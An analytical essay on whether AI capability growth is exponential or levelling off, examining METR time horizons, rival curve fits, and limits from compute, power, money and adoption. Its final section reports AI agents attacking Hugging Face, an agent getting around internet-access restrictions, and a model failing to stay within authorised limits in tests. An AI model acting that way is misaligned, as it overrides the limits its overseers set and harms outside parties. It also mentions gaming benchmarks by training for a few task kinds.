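METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is the length of task a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would take, a scale with a true zero, no fixed maximum and an obvious practical meaning. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

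In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania disputed the exponential trend. They fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that the curve's steepest point had already passed.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no reliable human time for a task, it usually relies on an expert's estimate. An AI system then attempts every task several times, and METR fits this curve to its passes and failures:

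p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t, because the logit of p is β·(ln h − ln t).

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the figures in a March note from METR (2026) imply a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. That makes β about 0.6, which gives the following success rates:

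| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

Finally, METR plots each system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives an exponential trend.

METR's method therefore fits a logistic curve for each system, but with task length on the horizontal axis instead of time. The curve's ceiling is a 100% success rate on very short tasks. If h followed a logistic curve over calendar time, it would approach a maximum as new systems came out. METR's use of logistic regression is not evidence for or against such a maximum.

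A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a system can work alone for 12 hours, or do anything a person can do in that time. In a January post on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) points out that AI systems are usually much faster than people on tasks they complete. Horizons also vary between kinds of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software tasks.

### Why a horizon can keep growing

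Suppose a system makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate of λ per hour of human work in the task. Its chance of getting through a task of length t without one is

p = e^(−λt)

Setting p to one half gives the 50% horizon:

h = ln 2 / λ

Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon, however low the rate already is.

| Fatal mistakes per 100 hours of work | Success on one-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
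| 69 | 50% | 1 hour |
| 35 | 71% | 2 hours |
| 17 | 84% | 4 hours |
| 9 | 92% | 8 hours |
| 4 | 96% | 16 hours |

Scores on a benchmark of one-hour tasks would rise by less each time the horizon doubled, first by 21 points, then by 13, 8 and 4. Similarly, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time has even odds of completing 69 steps in a row, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time has even odds of completing 138. Ge and colleagues themselves cite a finding that diminishing gains in single-step accuracy can produce exponential growth in task length.

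The horizon would stop growing if some mistakes never went away. Let the failure rate fall exponentially over calendar time T towards a permanent minimum λ0:

λ = λ0 + a·e^(−cT)

Substituting this into the formula for the horizon gives

h = (ln 2/λ0) / (1 + (a/λ0)·e^(−cT))

This is exactly a logistic curve in calendar time, with a ceiling of ln 2/λ0. If even the best future systems made one fatal mistake per 100 hours of work, the horizon would level off at 69 hours. The curve's inflection point would come when avoidable mistakes were as rare as permanent ones. Someone forecasting a logistic curve could therefore support the forecast by identifying mistakes that later systems keep making at the same rate.

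Real systems don't fail at a constant rate. If they did, the 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it is about 10%. One reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

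If failure rates on all tasks fall by half, the 50% and 80% horizons both double, so the ratio between them stays the same. That would explain why the two horizons have grown at nearly the same rate even though 80% success is a much stricter standard than 50%, a puzzle raised in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

### The sigmoid fitted by Ge, Bastani and Bastani

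Ge and colleagues used 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons in minutes, choosing its ceiling, growth rate and midpoint to minimise the average squared error. The fitted midpoint was 6 June 2025, so on this curve horizons have grown by less and less since then.

The midpoint implies a ceiling, though their text does not give it. On the task set in use at the time, METR (2026) put o3, released in April 2025, at 94 minutes and Grok 4, released in July, at 109 minutes. The level at the midpoint in early June was therefore about 100 minutes. A logistic curve levels off at twice its midpoint value, which here is about 200 minutes. Refitting the curve to eight of METR's published horizons, with the midpoint held at 6 June, gives a ceiling of about 210 minutes and a growth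 rate of about 3 a year. On that curve, horizons would reach 95% of the ceiling around June 2026, and future systems would never make fewer than about 20 fatal mistakes per 100 hours of work.

Ge and colleagues also tried a model with two components:

h = γ1·B·(1 + γ2·R)

B is the ability of the base model, R is the contribution of training it to reason step by step, and γ1 and γ2 are constants. R counts only for models with that training. B and R are multiplied because reasoning needs a good base model. Ge and colleagues fitted this model with B and R as logistic curves, as exponentials and as splines, which are flexible curves made of joined pieces. In the logistic version, the inflection point is 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. This version's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

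The table gives each curve's mean squared error, in minutes squared. The last column gives its square root, which is roughly the size of a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27.37 | 5 |
| Base and reasoning, logistic | 203.69 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 |
| Base and reasoning, splines | 511.80 | 23 |
| Base and reasoning, exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 |

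The single logistic has less than a tenth of the error of METR's exponential. However, Ge and colleagues measured all these errors on the same data they had used for fitting. They also acknowledged that the comparison is unfair because the methods minimised different things. They presented the S-curve as a plausible alternative and called continued exponential growth plausible too.

They also prove a theorem about multiplying several equally steep logistic curves whose midpoints are evenly spaced. The product grows exponentially before the first midpoint and levels off after the last. Between those points, its percentage growth rate keeps falling because each component stops contributing once it is complete. With two components, the rate roughly halves after the first midpoint and falls towards zero after the second. In METR's data, by contrast, doubling times became shorter after 2023. The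 fitted model can produce such a speed-up because reasoning adds nothing until it arrives and then raises the total. Another breakthrough could also speed up growth, as in Hart's successive surges, and Ge and colleagues agree that the data can't show whether one is coming.

### Minutes or logarithms

Measuring errors in minutes means the early systems barely affect the fit. METR considers it unimportant whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, since the long-run trend is similar either way. That sixfold difference changes a squared error by less than 0.01, while a 10% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was 173 minutes, adds about 300.

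The single logistic fits well in minutes partly because the early systems' horizons are so short that even large proportional errors on them add little to the total error. With a ceiling of 210 minutes and a growth rate of 3 a year, the curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 16 seconds in March 2023, while METR's estimate is 5.4 minutes. For GPT-2 it gives less than a thousandth of a second.

A fit in logarithms would treat these as enormous errors. To match the early data, the curve would have to start with a doubling time of about seven months, and its doubling time could not shorten after that, because percentage growth on a logistic curve only falls. But METR's doubling time on the old tasks was 196 days over the whole period, 165 days from 2023 and 109 days from 2024. A logistic fitted to the logarithms would therefore probably have a ceiling so high that it looked like an exponential.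 METR's original paper reported that a sigmoid's inflection point lay far in the future, and the difference in scale probably explains much of the disagreement.

Logarithms suit these measurements better because the errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. METR's error bars have typically run from about half the estimate to twice the estimate. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 95% interval ran from 81 to 411 minutes. The fit in minutes therefore gives the most weight to some of the least certain measurements. A typical miss of 5 minutes is much smaller than the uncertainty in the data, so it can't be strong evidence for the curve.

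Ge and colleagues had some reason to suspect a slowdown. On METR's old figures, the horizon doubled every 101 days between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, but about every 247 days between o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A logarithmic fit to only 2024 and 2025 could also have shown this slowdown. But the slowdown depended heavily on the last model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR put Claude Opus 4.5, released five days later, at 289 minutes on the same tasks, which shortens the doubling time since o3 to 137 days. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, but it is not among the 15 models that Ge and colleagues used.

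### What later systems scored

The table compares METR's measurements with the reconstructed logistic curve, which has a ceiling of 210 minutes. METR switched to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, so some models have two horizons.

| Model | Released | Old tasks (minutes) | New tasks (minutes) | Logistic curve (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 63 |
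| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 83 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 131 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 | – | 167 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 169 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 719 | 185 |

METR published its first estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint. akimakimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, recorded the estimate that day as 14.5 hours. METR reduced it to about 12 hours in March, after finding a mistake in its fitting procedure. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Astral Codex Ten ranks the preprint first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall of Fame", ahead of repeated official forecasts that growth in solar power would level off.

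The change of tasks complicates the comparison, because it raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Interpolating between o3 and GPT-5 on the new tasks gives a horizon of about 160 minutes in early June 2025. With its midpoint on that date, the logistic curve would level off at about 320 minutes (5 hours 20 minutes). A ceiling that low now looks very unlikely, because the main estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than twice as high and the lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview is three times as high.

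The measurements also rose faster than METR's original trend. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level, the best system in February 2026 would have had a horizon of about 6.8 hours, not 12. Dror Poleg's data dashboard, which covers METR's results up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, almost the same as the 131 days METR calculated in January.

These results are weaker evidence against the model with separate base and reasoning abilities, because it predicted near-exponential growth until the middle of 2026. Testing that model would require a reliable series of time horizons for later AI systems, but METR added no new systems to its public chart between May and the beginning of September.

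Some newer evidence concerns base ability, whose growth should have been slowing since late 2024 in that model. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports tests in which GPT-6 Astra had to answer without first writing out its reasoning, and estimates a 50% horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same group had forecast 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Base ability therefore doesn't appear to have levelled off. The tests differ from METR's, though, and GPT-6 Astra solved almost all of them, so the estimate is rough. Training a model to reason may also improve the answers it gives without written reasoning, in which case such tests don't isolate base ability.

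The conference version of the paper, *Position*, keeps the preprint's conclusion, but its title is now an assertion instead of a question. The abstract also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. This is reasonable, and an out-of-sample test on METR's later measurements would be a good start.

### Four curves through the same data

The failure of one S-curve does not show that growth is exponential. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, compares four possible shapes for AI ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic curve, a power law and an S-curve. It uses a Bayesian version of the ability-and-difficulty formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but assigns a difficulty to each task rather than each benchmark. A task's difficulty depends on how long it takes humans, but can vary between tasks of the same length.

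Ability in this model corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means exponential growth in hours. The model's S-curve also differs from the one Ge and colleagues fitted. After the model's curve passes its inflection point, percentage growth in the horizon starts to fall, but growth in hours may keep speeding up for some time.

All four shapes fit the data about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out results differed by at most about six points, which the author considers too small a difference to choose between them. The table gives the average date at which each shape reaches a given 50% horizon.

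| Shape of ability over time | One month of human work | 125 years of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

Even among curves without a ceiling, the choice of curve changes the projected date of the later milestone by two and a half years, and the S-curve almost never reaches either milestone. The data also did little to constrain the most extreme option, a curve that becomes infinite on a definite date. When the author fitted this curve, the estimated date hardly moved from the initial guess.

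Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the main analysis left out METR's data from before 2023, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Adding the older models brought the scores even closer together. All four curves fit poorly around a visible bend where growth speeds up. In a follow-up, Korenblit placed this bend in early 2024 and found that a line with a bend did slightly better than a straight one, though he called the result a lean rather than a clear win. Jacob Hilton thinks it unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to faster-than-exponential curves fitted to this kind of data.

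The four shapes fit equally well because they hardly differ over the period METR has measured. METR avoids fitting a logistic trend partly because the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. A logistic with a high enough ceiling fits as well as an exponential, so METR goes too far when it also calls the logistic a poor fit.

An alternative is to forecast from the trend's age instead of its shape. Astral Codex Ten suggests that someone who knows nothing else about a process should expect it to continue for about as long as it already has. If rapid AI progress is dated from 2019, this rule gives it another seven years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two. But the result depends on which trend one chooses. The faster growth in horizons began in early 2024, so in May 2026 the rule would have given it roughly even odds of ending within about two years.

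### Too few long tasks

It is becoming harder to measure whether horizons are still growing exponentially, because the best systems can do most of METR's tasks. The January revision increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had human completion times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. None of the tasks takes more than 30 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

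Earlier results had a similar weakness. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best systems of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that only 14 tasks in METR's original set fell in that range. A company could therefore move its position on the chart by training for a few kinds of task.

The choice of tasks affects the trend as well as individual models' time horizons. The revision lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for recent models. This shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, so the steeper trend is partly due to the new tasks.

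The fitting method can also make a strong system look better than it is. Systems occasionally fail very easy tasks, and METR's curve can fit these failures only by becoming shallower, which makes it cross the 50% line at a longer task length. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The mistake METR corrected in March also inflated recent horizons, by up to 20%.

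Excluding publicly available tasks reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning problems on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

Errors in measuring how long tasks take humans add to the problem. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are likely to include many overestimates. Roughly correcting for this and leaving out the public tasks lowers the horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes.

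This estimate is also about where the logistic curve of Ge and colleagues levels off after adjustment for the new tasks, so it would not by itself rule out their ceiling. But it still implies that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, as fast as METR's original trend. The uncertainties could therefore remove the recent acceleration, but they provide little evidence of a slowdown. These biases make strong systems look more capable, so they are more likely to hide a plateau than to create a false one.

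The best reasons to expect slower growth come from outside the horizon data. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January revision, estimates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The recent gains came partly from a rapid increase in computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Companies could increase this computing power quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but once it is a large share, it can grow only about as fast as total spending on computing power.

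## Limits on computing power, money and adoption

How soon that slower pace arrives depends on how long total spending on computing power can keep growing. Some inputs to AI have known limits. The share of firms using AI cannot exceed 100%, and a company cannot spend more than its customers, lenders and investors give it. Others, such as the number of chips in the world, have no known maximum, so forecasters can only estimate how many factories, power stations and grid connections people can build by a given date.

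### How fast the inputs have grown

Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites Epoch AI's estimate that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Part of this growth came from longer training runs, whose length has increased by a factor of about 1.5 a year. This cannot go on for long, because in about three years a 100-day run would become a year-long one, and rivals who started later on newer chips would finish first.

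Most of the growth comes from bigger and faster machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, about half from more chips and half from better chips. Their hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and their power needs by a factor of 2.0. The largest system in March 2025 was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 chips, $7 billion of hardware and a power demand of about 300 megawatts.

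Later data provide a small out-of-sample test of the power trend. If power doubles every year, 300 MW in March 2025 becomes about 950 MW by November 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest site that month at about 1,037 MW. Amazon runs this site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Colossus 2, the largest in September, is second at 946 MW. The exponential forecast was therefore about 8% too low after 20 months, although the two sources may measure power slightly differently.

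Computing capacity has grown faster than power because chips have become more efficient. Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. On a logistic curve, the growth rate would have kept falling, but Epoch AI's evidence of a further slowdown since 2024 is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

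### Electricity

If the largest site's power doubled every year from Colossus 2's 946 MW in September 2026, it would need 1.9 gigawatts (GW) in 2027, 3.8 in 2028, 7.6 in 2029 and 15.1 in 2030. The 2030 site would need about 19 times as much electricity as the city of San Diego, which uses about 0.8 GW on average. In 2033, the largest site would need 121 GW.

That is slightly more than the capacity of all the world's data centres today, which the International Energy Agency puts at 120 GW. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports the agency's forecast that companies will add another 120 GW by the end of the decade, three-quarters of it for AI. A single 15 GW site would account for a sixth of the new AI capacity. This is conceivable if one company far outspends the rest, but the doubling can't continue into the mid-2030s unless the world builds power stations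 much faster than the agency expects.

Pilz and colleagues extended their own trend from an earlier start and reached a lower figure for 2030, 9 GW. That is still the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses. They thought companies could probably obtain the two million chips and $200 billion of hardware such a system would need, and that power was the tightest constraint. Companies could partly avoid the power constraint by spreading one training run over several sites.

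The agency also follows 93 large AI sites by satellite. Their capacity rose from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years, almost tripling each year, and will reach about 50 GW when builders finish them. One more year of growth at that pace would require all of these sites to be finished. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* lists the largest single site expected in 2030 at 5.1 million H100 equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its computing power), compared with 1.1 million for Colossus 2. At one doubling every seven months, the largest site would reach 5.1 million in about 16 months.

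But more data centres could be built than the projects known today. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so most of those that will open in 2030 may not have been announced yet.

Grids are slower to build. Tom's Hardware reports that new renewable power plants take one to five years, and transmission lines can take three to five times as long. Some companies generate their own electricity with jet engines on site, but turbine blades are also in short supply. In Utah, residents' opposition and lawsuits have delayed Stratos, a planned 9 GW data centre that would use more electricity than the rest of the state. American projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, only about an eighth of what the four largest builders plan to spend in 2026.

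These obstacles delay companies' access to electricity but don't permanently limit it. They could slow growth for a decade, then ease as new power lines open. A logistic curve fitted during the slow years would show a ceiling that existed only because the grid had not caught up.

### Chips, data and money

Chip production has not reached a visible limit. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that Epoch AI counts about 20 million AI chips in the world's data centres. If the total doubled every nine months, it would reach about 200 million by the end of 2028.

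Data is harder to assess, because AI companies publish almost nothing about what they buy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) describes a disagreement among researchers. Some estimates suggest that better algorithms let models learn more from the same data, so a shortage would not stop progress. Other researchers hold that most of the progress credited to algorithms has been progress in data. Removing bad text from a training set may only help once, but companies can keep making new practice problems for their models, with the models' help.

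Money has the clearest limit. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $224 billion on capital investments in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025. After their first-quarter results, the Financial Times put their planned investments for 2026 at about $725 billion, and Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, have since raised their plans. AI explains most of the increase, though not all of the spending is for AI.

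If the total kept growing by 80% a year, it would reach $7.6 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of current annual US GDP. The four companies would have spent about $16 trillion between 2026 and 2030. The consulting firm McKinsey estimates that meeting demand will take $5.2 trillion of investment in data centres by 2030. The four companies could spend that much while increasing their budgets by less than 20% a year. So even under an optimistic forecast of demand, spending would grow much more slowly than it has since 2024.

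The ceiling could also fall suddenly. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but that outside investors pay for most of their spending. Satariano and colleagues report concerns that technology companies are spending faster than they can profit, and recall that booms in railways, electrification and the internet ended in downturns. If investors lost confidence, growth in spending would slow within months, even if engineers could still make progress with more chips.

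### What a limit on computing power does to capability

A ceiling on computing power need not be a ceiling on capability. The answer depends on how much each extra unit of compute adds. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Their figure corresponds to

ECI = c + 6.5·ln T

where T is training compute and c is a constant. Multiplying compute by ten adds 15 points, so exponential growth in compute gives a straight line.

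The table starts from one unit of compute. In one case, compute quadruples every year. In the other, it grows by three units every year, as it might if budgets and factory output stopped rising. Both cases reach four units after the first year.

| Year | Compute, fourfold growth | ECI points gained since year 0 | Compute, three more units a year | ECI points gained since year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
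| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 16 | 18 | 7 | 12.6 |
| 3 | 64 | 27 | 10 | 15 |
| 4 | 256 | 36 | 13 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 45 | 16 | 18 |

With steady additions, the gain falls from 9 points in the first year to 1.3 in the fifth. The score has no ceiling, although the slowdown looks like the top of an S-curve on a chart. It reaches 15 points in year 3, 30 points in year 33 and 45 points in year 333. A logistic curve fitted to the first five years would show a limit that does not exist, but the error would hardly matter for plans covering the next decade.

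Better algorithms let a company reach the same capability with less compute. If they cut the compute required to a third each year, they raise the score as much as tripling compute would, or about 7 points. Adding the 9 points from fourfold growth in compute gives 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch AI has measured since late 2024. The estimate may be slightly high because newer models tend to use both more compute and better algorithms, so a simple comparison between models can overstate the effect of compute.

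Genewein and colleagues split the growth differently. They estimate that better hardware contributes a factor of 1.5 a year, rising investment 2.5 and better algorithms 3. These multiply to about 11, which they round down to 10. If investment stopped rising, the other two factors would still give 4.5 a year. On the formula above, the index would then rise by about 10 points a year instead of 16, which would be a substantial slowdown but far from a plateau.

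That calculation assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast without more compute, which is doubtful. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training of its models. There is also evidence that recent algorithms help large models more than small ones. In one extreme case that they consider,

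capability = min(A, T)·T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and min means the smaller of the two. If T stops growing, better algorithms raise capability until A equals T. After that they add nothing, and capability stays at T². A limit on computing power would then become a true ceiling on capability, and it would take effect some time after the compute had stopped growing.

### People and firms that use AI

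Adoption is limited by the number of potential users, and this limit affects all the others because customers eventually have to pay for the computing power. OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025, 800 million in October 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026. It gained about 50 million users a month between February and October 2025, and about 20 million a month after that.

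If growth peaked in the middle of 2025 at around 600 million users, a logistic curve would level off at about 1.2 billion. One slow interval is weak evidence for that limit, especially as the figures are round numbers that the company published when it chose to. About 6 billion people use the internet, so the ceiling known in advance is several times higher. People may also have switched to a rival such as Google's Gemini, so one product's growth could slow while overall AI use kept rising.

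The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses avoids this problem because it covers AI in general. In September 2023, 3.7% of firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. Two years later, about 10% did. The Bureau then changed the question to ask about use in any business function, and the share rose to about 18%. The increase mostly reflects the use of AI in tasks such as marketing and accounting, which the old question could miss. An analyst who joined the two series would mistake the change in the question for a surge in adoption.

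The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports that the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the new question alone. The table extends two logistic curves that pass exactly through these figures.

| Ceiling | December 2025 | August 2026 | August 2028 | August 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of firms | 18% | 22% | 32% | 37% |
| 100% of firms | 18% | 22% | 37% | 56% |

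If the ceiling is 40%, adoption has just passed its midpoint and will soon slow down, but if it is 100%, the fastest growth is still more than three years away. The data are consistent with both, so they do not yet support any particular ceiling. As with hybrid corn, it would help to know whether switching would be profitable for those who haven't done it yet.

The survey also counts how many firms use AI, not how much they use it. A company that uses a chatbot to write one email counts as much as one that runs its whole software department with AI.

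### Growth that feeds on itself

So far, limits on inputs have appeared only as a source of slower growth. But AI may also help to produce its own inputs, above all better algorithms. If more capable systems speed up AI research, the percentage growth rate could rise as capability rises, which is called hyperbolic growth. Its simplest form is

dy/dt = a·y²

Dividing by y gives a percentage growth rate of a·y, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. The solution is

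y = 1/[a·(t* − t)]

where t* is a definite date on which y becomes infinite. Nothing physical can do that, so something must eventually slow the growth. The same brake that turns exponential growth into a logistic curve gives

dy/dt = a·y²·(1 − y/K)

The table compares percentage growth rates at different levels, using a ceiling of 100, an exponential rate of 50% a year and a = 0.01.

| Level y | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic | Hyperbolic with a ceiling |
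|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 45% | 10% | 9% |
| 25 | 50% | 37.5% | 25% | 19% |
| 50 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 75 | 50% | 12.5% | 75% | 19% |
| 90 | 50% | 5% | 90% | 9% |

In the last column, the rate keeps rising until y reaches half the ceiling, so accelerating growth does not show that the ceiling is far away. Growth in absolute terms peaks at two-thirds of the ceiling. A forecaster who assumed a logistic curve and doubled the level at that peak would estimate a ceiling of 133 instead of 100.

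Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the date at which growth becomes infinite is a product of the equation. He points out that AI systems improve in steps, because a person or an AI system has to design a new model, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. Growth can only become infinite by a fixed date if infinitely many cycles fit in before then, so the generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough.

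Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI research, imagined AI systems doing all the work of making computers faster, with the first doubling of speed taking two years. The AI systems would then run twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite.

Now suppose that no cycle can take less than three months, because factories and training runs need at least that long. After four years, speed has doubled five times and is 32 times the original. From then on it grows 16-fold every year, reaching 512 times the original after five years. The growth is exponential again, although it would still be hard for anyone to keep up with.

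Ord thinks the research cycle very likely has a minimum length, and describes a plausible sequence that ends in a logistic curve. Growth is exponential while people do most of the research. It accelerates as AI takes over more of the work and shortens the cycle. When the cycle can't get any shorter, growth settles into a faster exponential. Finally, it slows as capability approaches a ceiling. This ceiling could come from chips, training data or the design of the original system, and might be well below any limit on intelligence itself.

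He concludes that whether growth will explode depends on how research responds to levels of capability that no one has reached. Measurements from a few years therefore provide some evidence, but they can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues attempt such a measurement. They call acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up even with a fixed number of researchers and chips. In their model, this requires

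(return to research) × (research gain per ECI point) × (ECI gain from better algorithms) > 1

The return to research is the ratio of the growth in algorithmic efficiency to the growth in research effort. Both are estimated to have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is 1. The last term is 6.5, as in the formula for compute. The condition therefore holds if one extra ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive.

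The estimate of the actual gain is based on a comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early studies did not show that AI made engineers faster, but in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The product is then 0.56, so the loop is not self-sustaining.

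Even with a loop weaker than 1, AI can more than double the effect of extra researchers and chips without starting an explosion. If research effort rises by 1%, algorithms eventually become 1% more efficient. The better models add another 0.56% to research effort, which improves the algorithms again, and so on, for a total improvement of about 2.3%.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is fragile. They list other published figures for algorithmic progress, up to tenfold a year, and a survey by METR in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The table shows the results of using these figures in the same formula, with everything else unchanged.

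| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Loop if AI doubles productivity | Loop if AI quadruples productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination exceeds 1. That combination is probably too favourable, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is an overestimate, and research also needs computing power, which faster engineers do not supply. But 9% is an average over the whole period. If most of the gain came from the latest models, the average understates the loop's current strength.

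The laboratories' own reports are better evidence that the loop is strengthening than that it can sustain itself. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In its tests of research decisions, an unreleased model did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor without help.

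Lines of code and computing time are inputs to research, so an eightfold rise in code may not bring an eightfold rise in discoveries. OpenAI's 100-fold increase may also have started from a tiny share. Even if Clark's forecast is correct, full automation does not guarantee acceleration when each new improvement is harder to find than the last. The ECI has risen at a steady rate since late 2024, so it does not yet show a faster pace of research. That rate could hide a speedup if AI's help has been making up for slower growth in computing power.

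### Pauses

AI companies can also choose to slow down, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent had got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and use of its most capable models involving tools, and resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

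None of these decisions resulted from a shortage of chips, electricity or money, and no curve fitted to earlier data could have predicted them. Their effect on a chart depends on how long they last. At 14 ECI points a year, a two-week pause reduces progress by about half a point, which is too little to notice, and a six-month pause reduces it by about 7 points. Public charts mostly include released models, so progress can also appear to flatten when a company has a better system but withholds it.
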